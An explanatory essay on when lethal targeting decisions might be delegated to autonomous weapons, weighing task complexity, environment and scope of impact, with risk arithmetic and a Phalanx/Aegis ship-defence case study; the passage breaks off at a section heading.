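# When to delegate lethal decisions to machines: task complexity, environment and scope of impact as criteria

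## What it means to hand a lethal decision to a machine

A lethal decision is a decision to attack a particular target with force that can kill. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Landmines, which predate the current debate about such weapons, meet this definition. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told diplomats in *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) that at least 30 countries also had defensive systems that could pick out incoming rockets and missiles and shoot at them unaided.

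Armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons within narrow limits, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The weapons are usually aimed at missiles, radars and warships, civilians are mostly absent, and an operator who can call off the attack is almost always watching. Landmines are the major exception. The paper also lists trends that could erode these limits, including swarms, AI in targeting, and munitions that circle over an area until they find a target.

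Military demand for autonomous weapons is rising. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on American plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare. In November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on such weapons, because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

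### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of smaller tasks. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps, "find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess", which soldiers call the kill chain. These steps involve detecting a possible target, identifying it and keeping it in view, deciding whether to attack it, firing, and assessing the result. Either a person or a machine can do each step.

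| Step | Question | Done by a person | Done by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | A lookout sees a vehicle | A radar registers a fast object |
| Identify | What is it, where is it, and is it hostile? | An analyst compares images and reports | Software compares the signal with a stored pattern |
| Decide | Attack it or not, and with what? | A commander weighs the restrictions and approves | A rule applies: if the pattern matches, attack |
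| Fire | When to release the weapon? | A pilot presses the button | A computer aims and fires |
| Assess | Did it work, and is a second attack necessary? | Analysts study pictures of the site | A radar checks whether the object is still flying |

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the timeline of an airstrike aimed at Saddam Hussein. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, two weeks into the invasion of Iraq, he was supposedly in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target. Saddam Hussein was not there, and American soldiers captured him that December. The bomber and its weapons had worked, but either the sighting was wrong or he had left, and greater accuracy in the later steps could not have corrected that.

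The deciding step can be the longest because it includes so many tasks. Under the U.S. Air Force procedure, staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the commander's rules on the use of force, a list of places that no one may strike, and an estimate of the harm to bystanders, then obtain approval. Identification involves establishing whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of craft it is, and, where possible, what it intends to do. A sensor can often determine the type from a shape or a radio signal, but intent is harder to judge. The doctrine warns that a faster cycle carries more risk because it leaves less time for detailed coordination.

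### Autonomy belongs to a task

Because the tasks are separable, it makes little sense to call a weapon autonomous as a whole. In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin (2016) sorts the functions that a machine can perform alone into five areas: moving about, looking after its own condition, cooperating with other machines or people, gathering intelligence, and using force. A gun bolted to a ship's deck is an autonomous weapon if it chooses its own targets, while a drone that takes off, navigates and returns to base by itself is not if a person chooses everything it attacks.

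Homing missiles are a borderline case. A pilot who launches the American AMRAAM, a "fire and forget" air-to-air missile, does not need to guide it afterwards, because its own radar finds the target. But the pilot has already chosen which aircraft to attack, so the missile pursues the target without making the lethal decision. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, points out that if homing counted as selecting a target, autonomous weapons would have existed since the Second World War. However, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means.

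A person who uses a true autonomous weapon gives up the choice of the particular target. The weapon carries a target profile, the sensor pattern it treats as a target, such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and it attacks anything that matches. The profile can be very crude. Boulanin writes a landmine's profile as a single if-then rule that detonates the mine if the weight on it falls between two values. The person who lays the mine does not know who will step on it or when.

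A person firing a rifle judges one target at one moment, while a person launching an autonomous weapon judges a category of targets in advance, and a sensor reading then determines which member of the category the weapon attacks. The ICRC objects to the statement that such a machine "decides" anything, since a human always makes the decision to launch it. That is a fair point about responsibility, and it stops a commander from blaming the weapon, but it does not remove the practical difference between the two weapons.

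### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe supervision in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine needs that person's approval for each attack. A person is on the loop if the machine acts on its own while the person watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if no one can intervene in time.

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses cars to show both the appeal and the weakness of the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The cruise control that Mitsubishi introduced in 1992 warned of an object ahead but left the braking to the driver, who was therefore in the loop. Later systems brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver watches and can take over, which puts the driver on the loop. An emergency brake that acted too fast for any driver to override would put the driver out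 of the loop. But the right term depends on the task, since a driver who is on the loop for speed may still be steering by hand.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, or C-RAM, as his military example. C-RAM is a gun that shoots down incoming projectiles. It detects and tracks them automatically, an operator certifies the target, and the gun fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. The operator is formally in the loop, but a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise the weapon, with barely enough time for a human to react. Some critics conclude that a person in these conditions is really out of the loop.

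DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the loop terms altogether, because they indicate that a human is present but not whether that human understands what is happening. A person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is as much in the loop as one who studies the evidence and may refuse. This is a practical problem because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The terms are still useful for describing who can stop an attack and at what stage, but they don't show whether that person has the time and information to judge which attacks to stop.

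Supervision is also easy to confuse with how sophisticated a machine is and which task it performs. CNAS treats all three as separate and the task as the most important. A toaster and a landmine are both simple automatic devices, but the mine is dangerous because of its task. Deep Blue, the chess computer, was far more sophisticated than either and could not hurt anyone. A self-driving car may pick its own route while a person still chooses the destination. Likewise, an advanced military AI system may only propose targets to an officer who approves each one. The ICRC classes such software as decision support rather than as an autonomous weapon, though it considers both risky.

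How sophisticated a machine is affects how it fails. A mine follows a simple rule, and its failures are easy to foresee. For example, it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer of the same weight. Image-recognition software can make finer distinctions, but it may make mistakes that no human would. Boulanin cites an early experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a lion too slightly for people to notice, and the software labelled it a library.

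### Three rules from the law of war

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs every attack in an armed conflict, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most for the choice between people and machines.

Distinction requires the attacker to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only the fighters and military objects. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Some objects, such as warships and tanks, are military by nature. Others, such as a hotel that houses troops or a civilian lorry that carries them to the front, are lawful targets only while their use makes attacking them militarily worthwhile. The ICRC warns that a weapon built to strike utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. It adds that a sensor may register much the same movement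 when a soldier lays down a rifle to surrender as when another raises one to shoot.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Both also change with time and place, so destroying a radar in an empty field is a different decision from destroying the same radar beside a crowded school, even if its signal is identical.

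The rule of precautions in attack requires the people in charge to do everything feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that endanger fewer bystanders, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one, which is difficult when no one can recall the weapon.

All three rules bind people, not machines. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon must therefore be satisfied in advance that every attack it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would comply with them. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits on targets, place and duration, and doubts that anyone could realistically use such weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Other lawyers and many governments take a less restrictive view.

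### Why militaries delegate, and why others object

The oldest motive for delegating lethal decisions to machines is speed. Rockets and missiles can arrive too fast and in too great a number for people to aim at each one. Another motive is lost communications, because an enemy will try to jam the link between an uncrewed vehicle and its operator, and radio works badly under water. This reason applies only when the vehicle has no link and its target moves. CNAS notes that a connection no better than a 1990s dial-up modem would be enough for a person to approve a target, and that a vehicle with no connection could still strike fixed sites that a person had chosen beforehand. A country may also build autonomous weapons simply because it fears that its rivals will.

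Militaries also want larger forces and fewer crew deaths. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside piloted fighters, which, according to DiNapoli, should enlarge the fleet and protect pilots at a lower cost than current fighter jets. These are reasons to take people out of the aircraft, but a remote operator could still choose the targets. Once there are more aircraft than operators can follow, they also become reasons to delegate the lethal decision.

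Another argument for delegation is humanitarian: soldiers kill people they should not out of rage, revenge and exhaustion, while machines don't get angry, seek revenge or tire. Horowitz reports that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others hope machines might therefore commit fewer such killings. He also gives the opposing example of a soldier who sees that an enemy is about to give up and holds fire, whereas a machine would carry out its instructions. Both arguments are predictions about weapons that mostly did not exist when he wrote in 2016.

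Opponents also argue that if a machine kills civilians in a situation its programmer never imagined and its commander could not have predicted, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Others object to such weapons no matter how well they perform. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the targeting of human beings by machines a "moral red line", in a statement carried by ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Pope Leo XIV had criticised the delegation of force to machines that May, according to a contributor's essay for the ICRC, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026). The essay also predicts that poorer and weaker societies will suffer most, because they can neither make such weapons nor defend themselves against them. The ICRC (2026) wants states to keep warfare "governed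 by humans, not machines".

Strategists also worry that autonomous weapons could start a war that no one chose. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs interacted so quickly that the US stock market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. The Center for a New American Security fears a "flash war", in which the autonomous weapons of hostile countries set one another off in the same way.

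### One answer for every decision?

Lethal decisions differ from one another, though much of the debate over whether machines should make them at all treats them as alike. Suppose that a gun on a ship fires by itself at an incoming missile. It has seconds to act, and its task is narrow because it only has to detect whether a fast object is flying at the ship. If it is wrong, it may destroy an aircraft and kill the crew. That is a grave error, but the harm is confined to the sky around the ship, and an operator can switch the gun off before it fires at anything else.

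Suppose a computer orders a nuclear strike because its sensors detect an apparent attack. Time is short here too, but someone has to judge whether the warning is genuine, who launched the missiles, and what response, if any, would leave the country better off. A mistake could kill millions and provoke nuclear retaliation, and switching off the computer would not undo it. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbade American agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use.

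Speed is the strongest argument for the ship's automatic gun, but it also applies to the nuclear computer, so it cannot settle alone whether to delegate a decision. A blanket rule would not work either, because banning all machine decisions would disarm the ship and permitting them all would allow the nuclear computer. According to an ICRC working paper (2019), the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the environment. The nuclear case shows that it also matters how far the harm from an error could spread and whether anyone could stop it.

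## The three criteria and how to choose with them

Three criteria help determine whether a machine should make a lethal decision: how complex the task is, how open and changeable the environment is, and how far harm could spread if the decision were wrong. Writers on autonomous weapons have dealt with all three, though usually one or two at a time. Some wanted to estimate the risk of accidents, and others wanted to work out which weapons states should restrict or what a commander must do before launching one. A military can use signs drawn from their work to rate a decision on each criterion.

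| Criterion | Easier to delegate | Harder to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Low: a few measurable features identify the target, and its status rarely changes | High: the target's status depends on behaviour, use or intent, and someone must weigh the harm to bystanders |
| Environment | Closed: small, familiar and free of civilians, with little enemy interference | Open: large, crowded or changing, with an enemy who can jam and deceive |
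| Scope: spread | Small: a light warhead, few rounds, short range, a single weapon | Large: heavy or numerous munitions, long range, many identical weapons, a risk of escalation |
| Scope: reversibility | High: a person can notice a failure and stop it before the next attack | Low: no one can recall the weapon, or the enemy will respond before anyone corrects the error |

The ratings belong to one decision in one setting, so the same gun can rate differently on the open sea and in a port.

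### Task complexity

Task complexity is the number of distinctions, steps and judgements of context that a correct decision requires. A decision about an incoming missile requires few, because the missile's speed and direction are almost enough to identify it. An enemy command post is harder to identify. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, suggests that a machine could find one by searching for tents with heavy radio emissions. A field hospital can also have tents and radios, so this profile would need at least one more distinction to be safe.

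Complexity also rises when a target can gain or lose its legal protection quickly. A tank rarely becomes civilian during an attack, but a soldier can surrender in a second. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm institute and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), therefore expects weapons aimed at people to need human supervision or direct human control in all circumstances. It allows that a weapon aimed only at objects might operate without a supervisor in a few narrow settings, if its limits and surroundings already keep protected people safe.

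Better image recognition makes a machine more accurate at identification, but it does not make the harder tasks simple, because they also require judgements after identification. Deveraux quotes the philosopher Leonard Kahn, who holds that "there is no algorithm for determining whether someone is a combatant", and replies that engineers could program a machine to recognise a person who carries a weapon, wears an enemy uniform and is in enemy-held territory. Deveraux expects that machines will later recognise signs of surrender too. A person's weapon, uniform and location may show that they are a fighter, but the attacker must still judge whether the fighter is badly wounded or giving up, and whether the harm to bystanders would be excessive.

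People can take a larger or smaller part in a decision to suit its complexity. Boulanin and colleagues use a scale of four levels, building on work by Daniele Amoroso, Guglielmo Tamburrini and others. At the first level, people deliberate about the target before every attack. At the second, the machine lists targets and people choose among them. At the third, a person in the loop approves or refuses each target the machine picks, and at the fourth, a person on the loop can only veto its attacks. The right level depends on the weapon and its use. A gun that shoots down rockets may have to operate at the fourth, while an airstrike in a town calls for the first. A cautious policy would make the first level the default and allow less human control only for the kinds of weapon and use that states agree on. Automation bias weakens human control at the second and third levels, and Boulanin and colleagues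 warn that both amount to autonomy if people simply approve what the machine proposes.

### Environment

The environment can be closed and predictable or open, crowded and contested. Boulanin and colleagues judge it by four properties. It is predictable if the area is small and unlikely to change during the attack. It is observable if users can study it beforehand and keep watching it through sensors. It is controllable if they can keep civilians out with fences, warnings or exclusion zones. It is adversarial to the extent that an enemy can interfere with those measures and with the weapon.

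A setting can be favourable in one respect and bad in another. The deep sea has few civilians, but radio works so badly there that an operator can hardly observe what a weapon encounters. A drone camera may give a clear view of a city street, but no one can predict or control the traffic there.

The farther and longer a weapon searches, the more of the environment it encounters. The US Air Force and Army once developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, which would search an area for ground targets and attack them by itself. Tests were successful, but according to Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of wrongful engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. A longer mission would have given the munition more chances to encounter something that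 resembled a target, even though its ability to recognise targets would have been the same.

Militaries can compensate for a difficult environment, up to a point. Boulanin and colleagues divide the means of control into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment and human supervision, and argue that more of one can partly make up for too little of another. If troops cannot clear civilians from an area, they can narrow the target profile and have an operator watch the attack. An enemy can cut off that supervision when it is most needed by jamming the radio link, but limits set before launch still apply.

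The assessment therefore includes what a weapon does after losing contact. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes three settings. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, and protects itself by jamming or other non-lethal means. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A fail-deadly weapon may choose new targets.

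### Scope of impact

Scope of impact has two parts, spread and reversibility. Spread is how far the harm from a wrong decision could reach, including further wrong decisions and any escalation. Reversibility is whether anyone can halt, recall or correct the failure before its consequences grow. Deaths cannot be undone, so reversibility refers to limiting further harm after the first error.

An error that affects a wide area can be easier to reverse than one that affects a single target. A faulty jammer might block friendly radios across a region, but the disruption ends when someone switches it off. A torpedo that sinks a neutral warship hits only one vessel, but an apology may not stop the crisis that follows.

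Scharre combines much of this into a single measure, damage potential, or the damage a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person could intervene. It depends on how dangerous each attack is, how long a person takes to notice and respond, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A rough upper limit on the number of wrongful attacks is the number of shots on board or the rate of attack multiplied by the response time, whichever is smaller. A weapon that attacks every ten seconds could make six errors if its operator needs a minute to stop it, but only two if it carries two missiles.

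Scharre shows how much scope can vary for the same task by comparing four weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so a sensor fault could mislead it only within a small area. Harpy, a munition that needs no known target, searches for more than two and a half hours. It has more chances to find a wrong target but can attack only one. The other two are hypothetical reusable drones that could carry several missiles and stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours. A person approves each shot from one drone and can stop the attacks after the first error, while the other drone needs no approval and could keep attacking wrong targets until it has used all its missiles.

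Scharre deliberately leaves law and morality aside and assumes that the weapon usually works. Damage potential is therefore a good measure of scope, but low damage potential does not make it right to delegate a complex judgement. For example, a drone armed with a pistol has little damage potential but could still shoot a man who is trying to surrender.

Harm can also spread without any malfunction. Suppose a country sends an armed autonomous drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis, and the drone correctly identifies an enemy radar and destroys it. The radar would have been a proper target in a war, but no government had decided to start one. Testing the drone's accuracy would not have revealed the danger that its strike could start a war.

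### Correlated failure and runaway interaction

People and machines differ in how many errors they make and in how those errors are distributed. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, because people differ. Identical machines run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all. Correlated failure occurs when the same fault appears at once in many copies of a machine or in many decisions by one machine.

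Scharre gives the example of eight F-22s, American fighter jets, that suffered total computer failure as they crossed the International Date Line on the type's first deployment to the Pacific. The line's location was known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to crossing it. Sending eight aircraft instead of one gave no protection. Backup equipment has the same weakness if a single event can disable all of it. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

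Runaway interaction, in which machines trigger one another's actions as in the feared "flash war", is a different danger because it does not require a fault in any machine. According to US regulators, in the stock market crash of May 2010 a program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs then reacted to it. Other researchers disputed this account and found several causes, though Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

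Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers", which halt trading if a price drops too quickly. On one day in August 2015 they tripped more than 1,000 times. War has no referee to impose a similar pause, and enemies will not show each other their software, so neither side can test beforehand how its weapons would interact with the other's. A person who must approve each attack can act as a circuit breaker. Even if the person is no more accurate than the machine, the approval step gives people time to notice the first error before a second follows.

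### Comparing a person, a machine and an alternative

The criteria describe a decision but do not say who should make it. For that, a military has to compare what each option would cost if it failed to act with the harm it would do by acting wrongly. The comparison has six steps:

1. Define the decision: the type of target, the area, the period and the military purpose.
2. List the options: a person, a machine and any alternative capability that serves the same purpose.
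3. For each option, estimate the expected loss from failing to act, which is the chance of missing the threat or responding too late multiplied by the resulting loss.
4. Estimate the expected harm from wrongful engagements, which is their expected number multiplied by the harm that each would do. Task complexity and environment mainly affect the number, and scope mainly affects the harm.
5. Add the two amounts, then check the worst failure that could realistically happen. Reject any option whose worst case would be intolerable, even if its average is the best.
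6. If no option is acceptable, tighten the limits on area, time, targets or ammunition and compare again, or do not attack.

The second step is easy to neglect because people arguing about autonomous weapons usually consider only two choices. A ship might use a decoy to draw a missile away, and a drone might jam an attacker instead of shooting. These measures can fail, but their failure does not usually kill a bystander. Human control also requires enough staff. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people needed to operate uncrewed vehicles safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload (the weapon or other equipment on board), and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. A force with fewer operators should not count on the accuracy of a fully staffed team.

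For the fourth step, *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, usefully divides risk into four parts, adapting a breakdown from climate change research. Hazard is the source of danger, such as a large warhead or poor target recognition. Exposure is everyone and everything within its reach. Vulnerability is how badly they would be harmed, and it is higher for people who cannot leave the area. Response is whatever could reduce the harm, from a remote off switch to independent inspections. The breakdown shows why no criterion should be an automatic veto. Blanchard and colleagues point out that even a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact were negligible.

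Blanchard and colleagues also rate risks on a grid of severity against likelihood, but this method needs the fifth step to supplement it. In their illustrative grid, the lowest likelihood band runs from zero to 20 per cent, and a harm of the greatest severity in that band counts as a "low" risk. A disaster with a chance of 1 in 1,000 would therefore get the same rating as one with a chance of 19 per cent. They present the grid as a starting point and mention continuous scales as a possible improvement. They would also raise the rating when the evidence is weak, so a poorly understood error that seems unlikely may rank with a likelier one that researchers understand well.

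How much risk to accept is a question of values. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy to make the trade-off explicit:

(interference with a principle × weight of that principle) ÷ (importance of the military benefit × weight of the interest it serves)

In the formula, the principle might be distinction and the interest might be national security. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon. The formula is deliberately left without numbers because states have not agreed on any and the choice could seem arbitrary. People can therefore use it to see what they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

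Deveraux is more concerned with who makes the comparison and who is accountable for it. The monograph recommends four safeguards: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Only trained and certified staff would plan an attack with an autonomous weapon. A commander of suitable rank would authorise it, but only higher headquarters could authorise the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory. A checklist would set the flight path, the area, the permitted targets and how long the weapon could operate without human contact. After a wrongful engagement, investigators would establish what went wrong and might record it in a database, like the one for aviation accidents, to improve later estimates.

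Deveraux's proposal that the required certainty should vary with the situation is more debatable. Deveraux wants high certainty for a planned attack that might kill civilians, but accepts less when enemy forces are about to overrun a position. The procedure partly supports this, because the expected loss from failing to act is much greater in the second case. But desperation does not reduce the harm of a mistake. Soldiers about to be overrun may have reason to fire at indistinct figures in an empty field, but much less reason to do so beside a refugee camp.

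### A toy example

Suppose a military expects 20 engagements and must choose between a person and a machine. All the numbers are invented. The person engages wrongfully 2 per cent of the time, and each error is independent. The machine usually makes no errors, but it has a 1 in 200 chance of having a fault that makes all 20 engagements wrongful.

The person's expected number of wrongful engagements is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4. The machine's is 20 × 1/200 = 0.1, a quarter as many. The machine compares less favourably in the other rows of the table.

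| Measure | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 20 engagements are correct | About 67% | 99.5% |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of five or more wrongful engagements | About 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that all 20 are wrong | Practically zero | 1 in 200 |
| Expected harm if harm grows with the square of the number of errors | 0.55 | 2.0 |

The machine is the better choice if each wrongful engagement does the same amount of harm, however many others occur. That assumption might be roughly true of a gun that fires at uncrewed drones over an empty sea. But total harm often grows faster than the number of errors. An enemy may accept one mistaken attack as an accident but treat five as the start of a war, and the machine is about 130 times as likely as the person to make at least five. The last row assumes that two errors are four times as bad as one,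 and three are nine times as bad. On that assumption, the machine's expected harm is more than three times the person's, although the accuracy of both is unchanged.

Deploying copies of the machine makes the worst case larger. Ten machines that share the same fault would still average 0.1 wrongful engagements each, but with a 1 in 200 chance of 200 at once. By contrast, if a single machine must stop after five engagements until a person has checked the results, and that person can recognise the fault, its worst case falls from 20 wrongful engagements to five and its average from 0.1 to 0.025. Even with escalating harm, the expected figure is 0.125, well below the person's 0.55. A modest limit on ammunition can therefore reduce expected harm more than a large improvement in accuracy.

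The example so far leaves out the loss from failing to act. Suppose that over the same 20 engagements the person would respond too late twice on average, and the machine 0.2 times. A decoy would fail once but could not attack anyone. If a missed threat is as bad as a wrongful engagement, the totals are 2.4 for the person, 0.3 for the machine and 1.0 for the decoy, so the machine still has the best average. If 20 wrongful engagements would be intolerable, the machine is ruled out and the decoy is the next choice, ahead of the person. The decoy needs a worst-case check too, because an enemy who learned to recognise one decoy could get past all of them.

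### Where the estimates can fail

The three criteria affect one another, so adding up three separate scores would be misleading. A longer flight exposes the weapon to a more varied environment, which makes its task more complex because it must tell more things apart. A longer flight also means that people must wait longer before they can correct an error. Engineers can respond with more capable software, but Scharre notes that greater complexity makes a weapon harder for its operators to predict. Setting limits such as flight time first and then rating the decision as a whole is safer, since changing one limit can alter all three ratings.

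The error rates in the example are also less certain than they look. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and a given user. People's reliability also depends on the task and the conditions. The 2 per cent might be right for a rested officer with a clear picture of the scene, but far too low for a tired one following several screens. Boulanin and colleagues also report that some operators ignore a machine's correct warnings because it has raised false alarms before, which is the opposite of automation bias.

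Human errors can also be correlated. If 20 officers rely on the same false intelligence report, or approve targets from the same faulty software, they may all make the same mistake. The worst case is then the same as with a machine. People guard against correlated failure only if they have some separate evidence and are free to refuse.

Rare faults are especially hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a fault affects fewer than 1 mission in 200, testers would need about 600 independent missions without the fault, in conditions that match real use. Without such evidence, organisations tend to rely on opinion. Scharre recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Even a correct estimate can mislead people who forget how often the risk recurs. A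 weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would do so about 100 times in a million encounters.

The most serious difficulty is that an enemy can make a 1 in 200 fault happen more often. Once they discover what triggers it, they can create those conditions on purpose, perhaps by sending false signals or exploiting the weapon's predictable reactions. Something similar may have contributed to the stock market crash of 2010, since US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Testing under normal conditions cannot show how often a weapon will fail against someone who has studied it. The worst-case check should therefore assume that the enemy has found the fault, and count only the limits that would still hold, such as the number of rounds on board or the amount of fuel.

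## Ship defence against incoming missiles: Phalanx and Aegis

Phalanx is a ship's gun that can find an incoming missile and shoot at it without human help. The US Navy has used it since 1980, often alongside Aegis, the system of radar, computers and missiles that protects American cruisers and destroyers at longer range. Missile defence looks like the easiest case for delegation, and some proposed rules on autonomous weapons would exempt it. But crews have also hit friendly forces and civilians with these weapons, which shows that the case for delegation has limits even here.

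### How the two systems work

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun and two radars on one mount. The gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, according to *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics. The brochure calls Phalanx the only close-in weapon in service that can carry out the whole sequence alone, from searching for a target to checking that the target has been destroyed.

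The search radar sweeps the area around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within set limits. If the object passes, the second radar measures its path more precisely, and the computer calculates where it will be when the rounds arrive. The gun then fires. The radar tracks both the rounds and the target, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. Because the checks use only speed and direction, they do not show whose aircraft or missile it is.

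Operators choose whether the gun does all this automatically. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, lists automatic and manual modes, and local and remote control panels. In manual mode the radar still tracks objects and is supposed to sound an alarm, but the gun will not open fire, according to defence and industry sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. *Last line of defense*, a page from the prime contractor, RTX, describes a later version with equipment that lets operators see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

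Aegis covers a much larger area and gives its crew more choices. Its computers merge the reports of several sensors into a single track for each object. NAVSEA, the Navy command that builds and maintains ships, describes operators selecting a weapon while the computers calculate when to fire and where to intercept. The crew can also hand over more of the work. Brookings' *In the Loop* describes four modes:

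- **Semi-automatic:** people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot.
- **Automatic special:** people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to follow them.
- **Automatic:** operators receive the data, but the system works without them.
- **Casualty:** the system does whatever it calculates will best protect the ship.

Crews set up automatic fire in advance with "doctrine statements", which tell the computer what to do with any object that meets certain conditions. Under a hypothetical statement, the system might engage any object that comes from a hostile coast, flies below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres a second, and sends no friendly identification signal. The officer who approves such a rule may have hours to consider it, far longer than the seconds that may be available for vetoing a shot.

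The crew can override Aegis in any mode. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) adds that the crew can quickly return the system to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are flying nearby. Crews also prevent weapons from firing by accident. FAS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide, allows automatic engagement at the commander's discretion but still requires operators to act before any gun or missile can fire.

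### How much time a crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. The distance at which that happens depends on the height of the antenna and of the missile:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height in metres + √missile height in metres)

For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. The table shows how long the missile takes to cover that distance at slightly below the speed of sound and at about two and a half times that speed. It assumes that the gun has a range of one mile (1.6 km) and that the crew's radar detects the missile the moment it appears.

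| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 seconds | 33 seconds |
| From the horizon to the gun's range | 87 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Inside the gun's range | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Rounds Phalanx could fire in that time, at 4,500 a minute | About 400 | About 140 |

No one could study a target and approve the shot in the last two to five seconds. Phalanx can open fire two seconds after detecting a target, according to the Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996).

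Longer-range missiles leave more time for human judgement. If a crew needs 30 seconds to identify an object and decide whether to fire, the slower missile will still be almost 19 km away, but the faster one will be only 2 km away, just outside the gun's range. If several arrive at once, the crew must also divide its attention among them. A propeller drone flying at the same height at 50 metres a second would take about nine minutes to reach the ship, so speed does not justify automatic fire at everything a ship has to shoot down.

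The hardest human decision may therefore be when to switch Phalanx to automatic. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, had kept Phalanx in manual mode so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in the crowded Gulf, and could not switch it in time. The attack shows that failing to act can be deadly, but it does not clearly support delegation. Industry sources questioned the captain's reasoning, and the alarm should have sounded even in manual mode. If the radar or its operators missed the missile, a different setting might not have saved the ship.

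Crews can also make the decision themselves while a missile is distant and leave it to a machine once the missile is close. In 1988 two American warships in a convoy held fire as a Silkworm, a Chinese-designed anti-ship missile, flew nearby. One commander was within about a minute of launching a defensive missile, while Phalanx stood ready to fire automatically if the Silkworm came close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. The crews could wait because the Phalanx gun would cover the last few seconds. An officer involved said afterwards that firing would have been correct, but holding fire had not been wrong.

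### Rating the case

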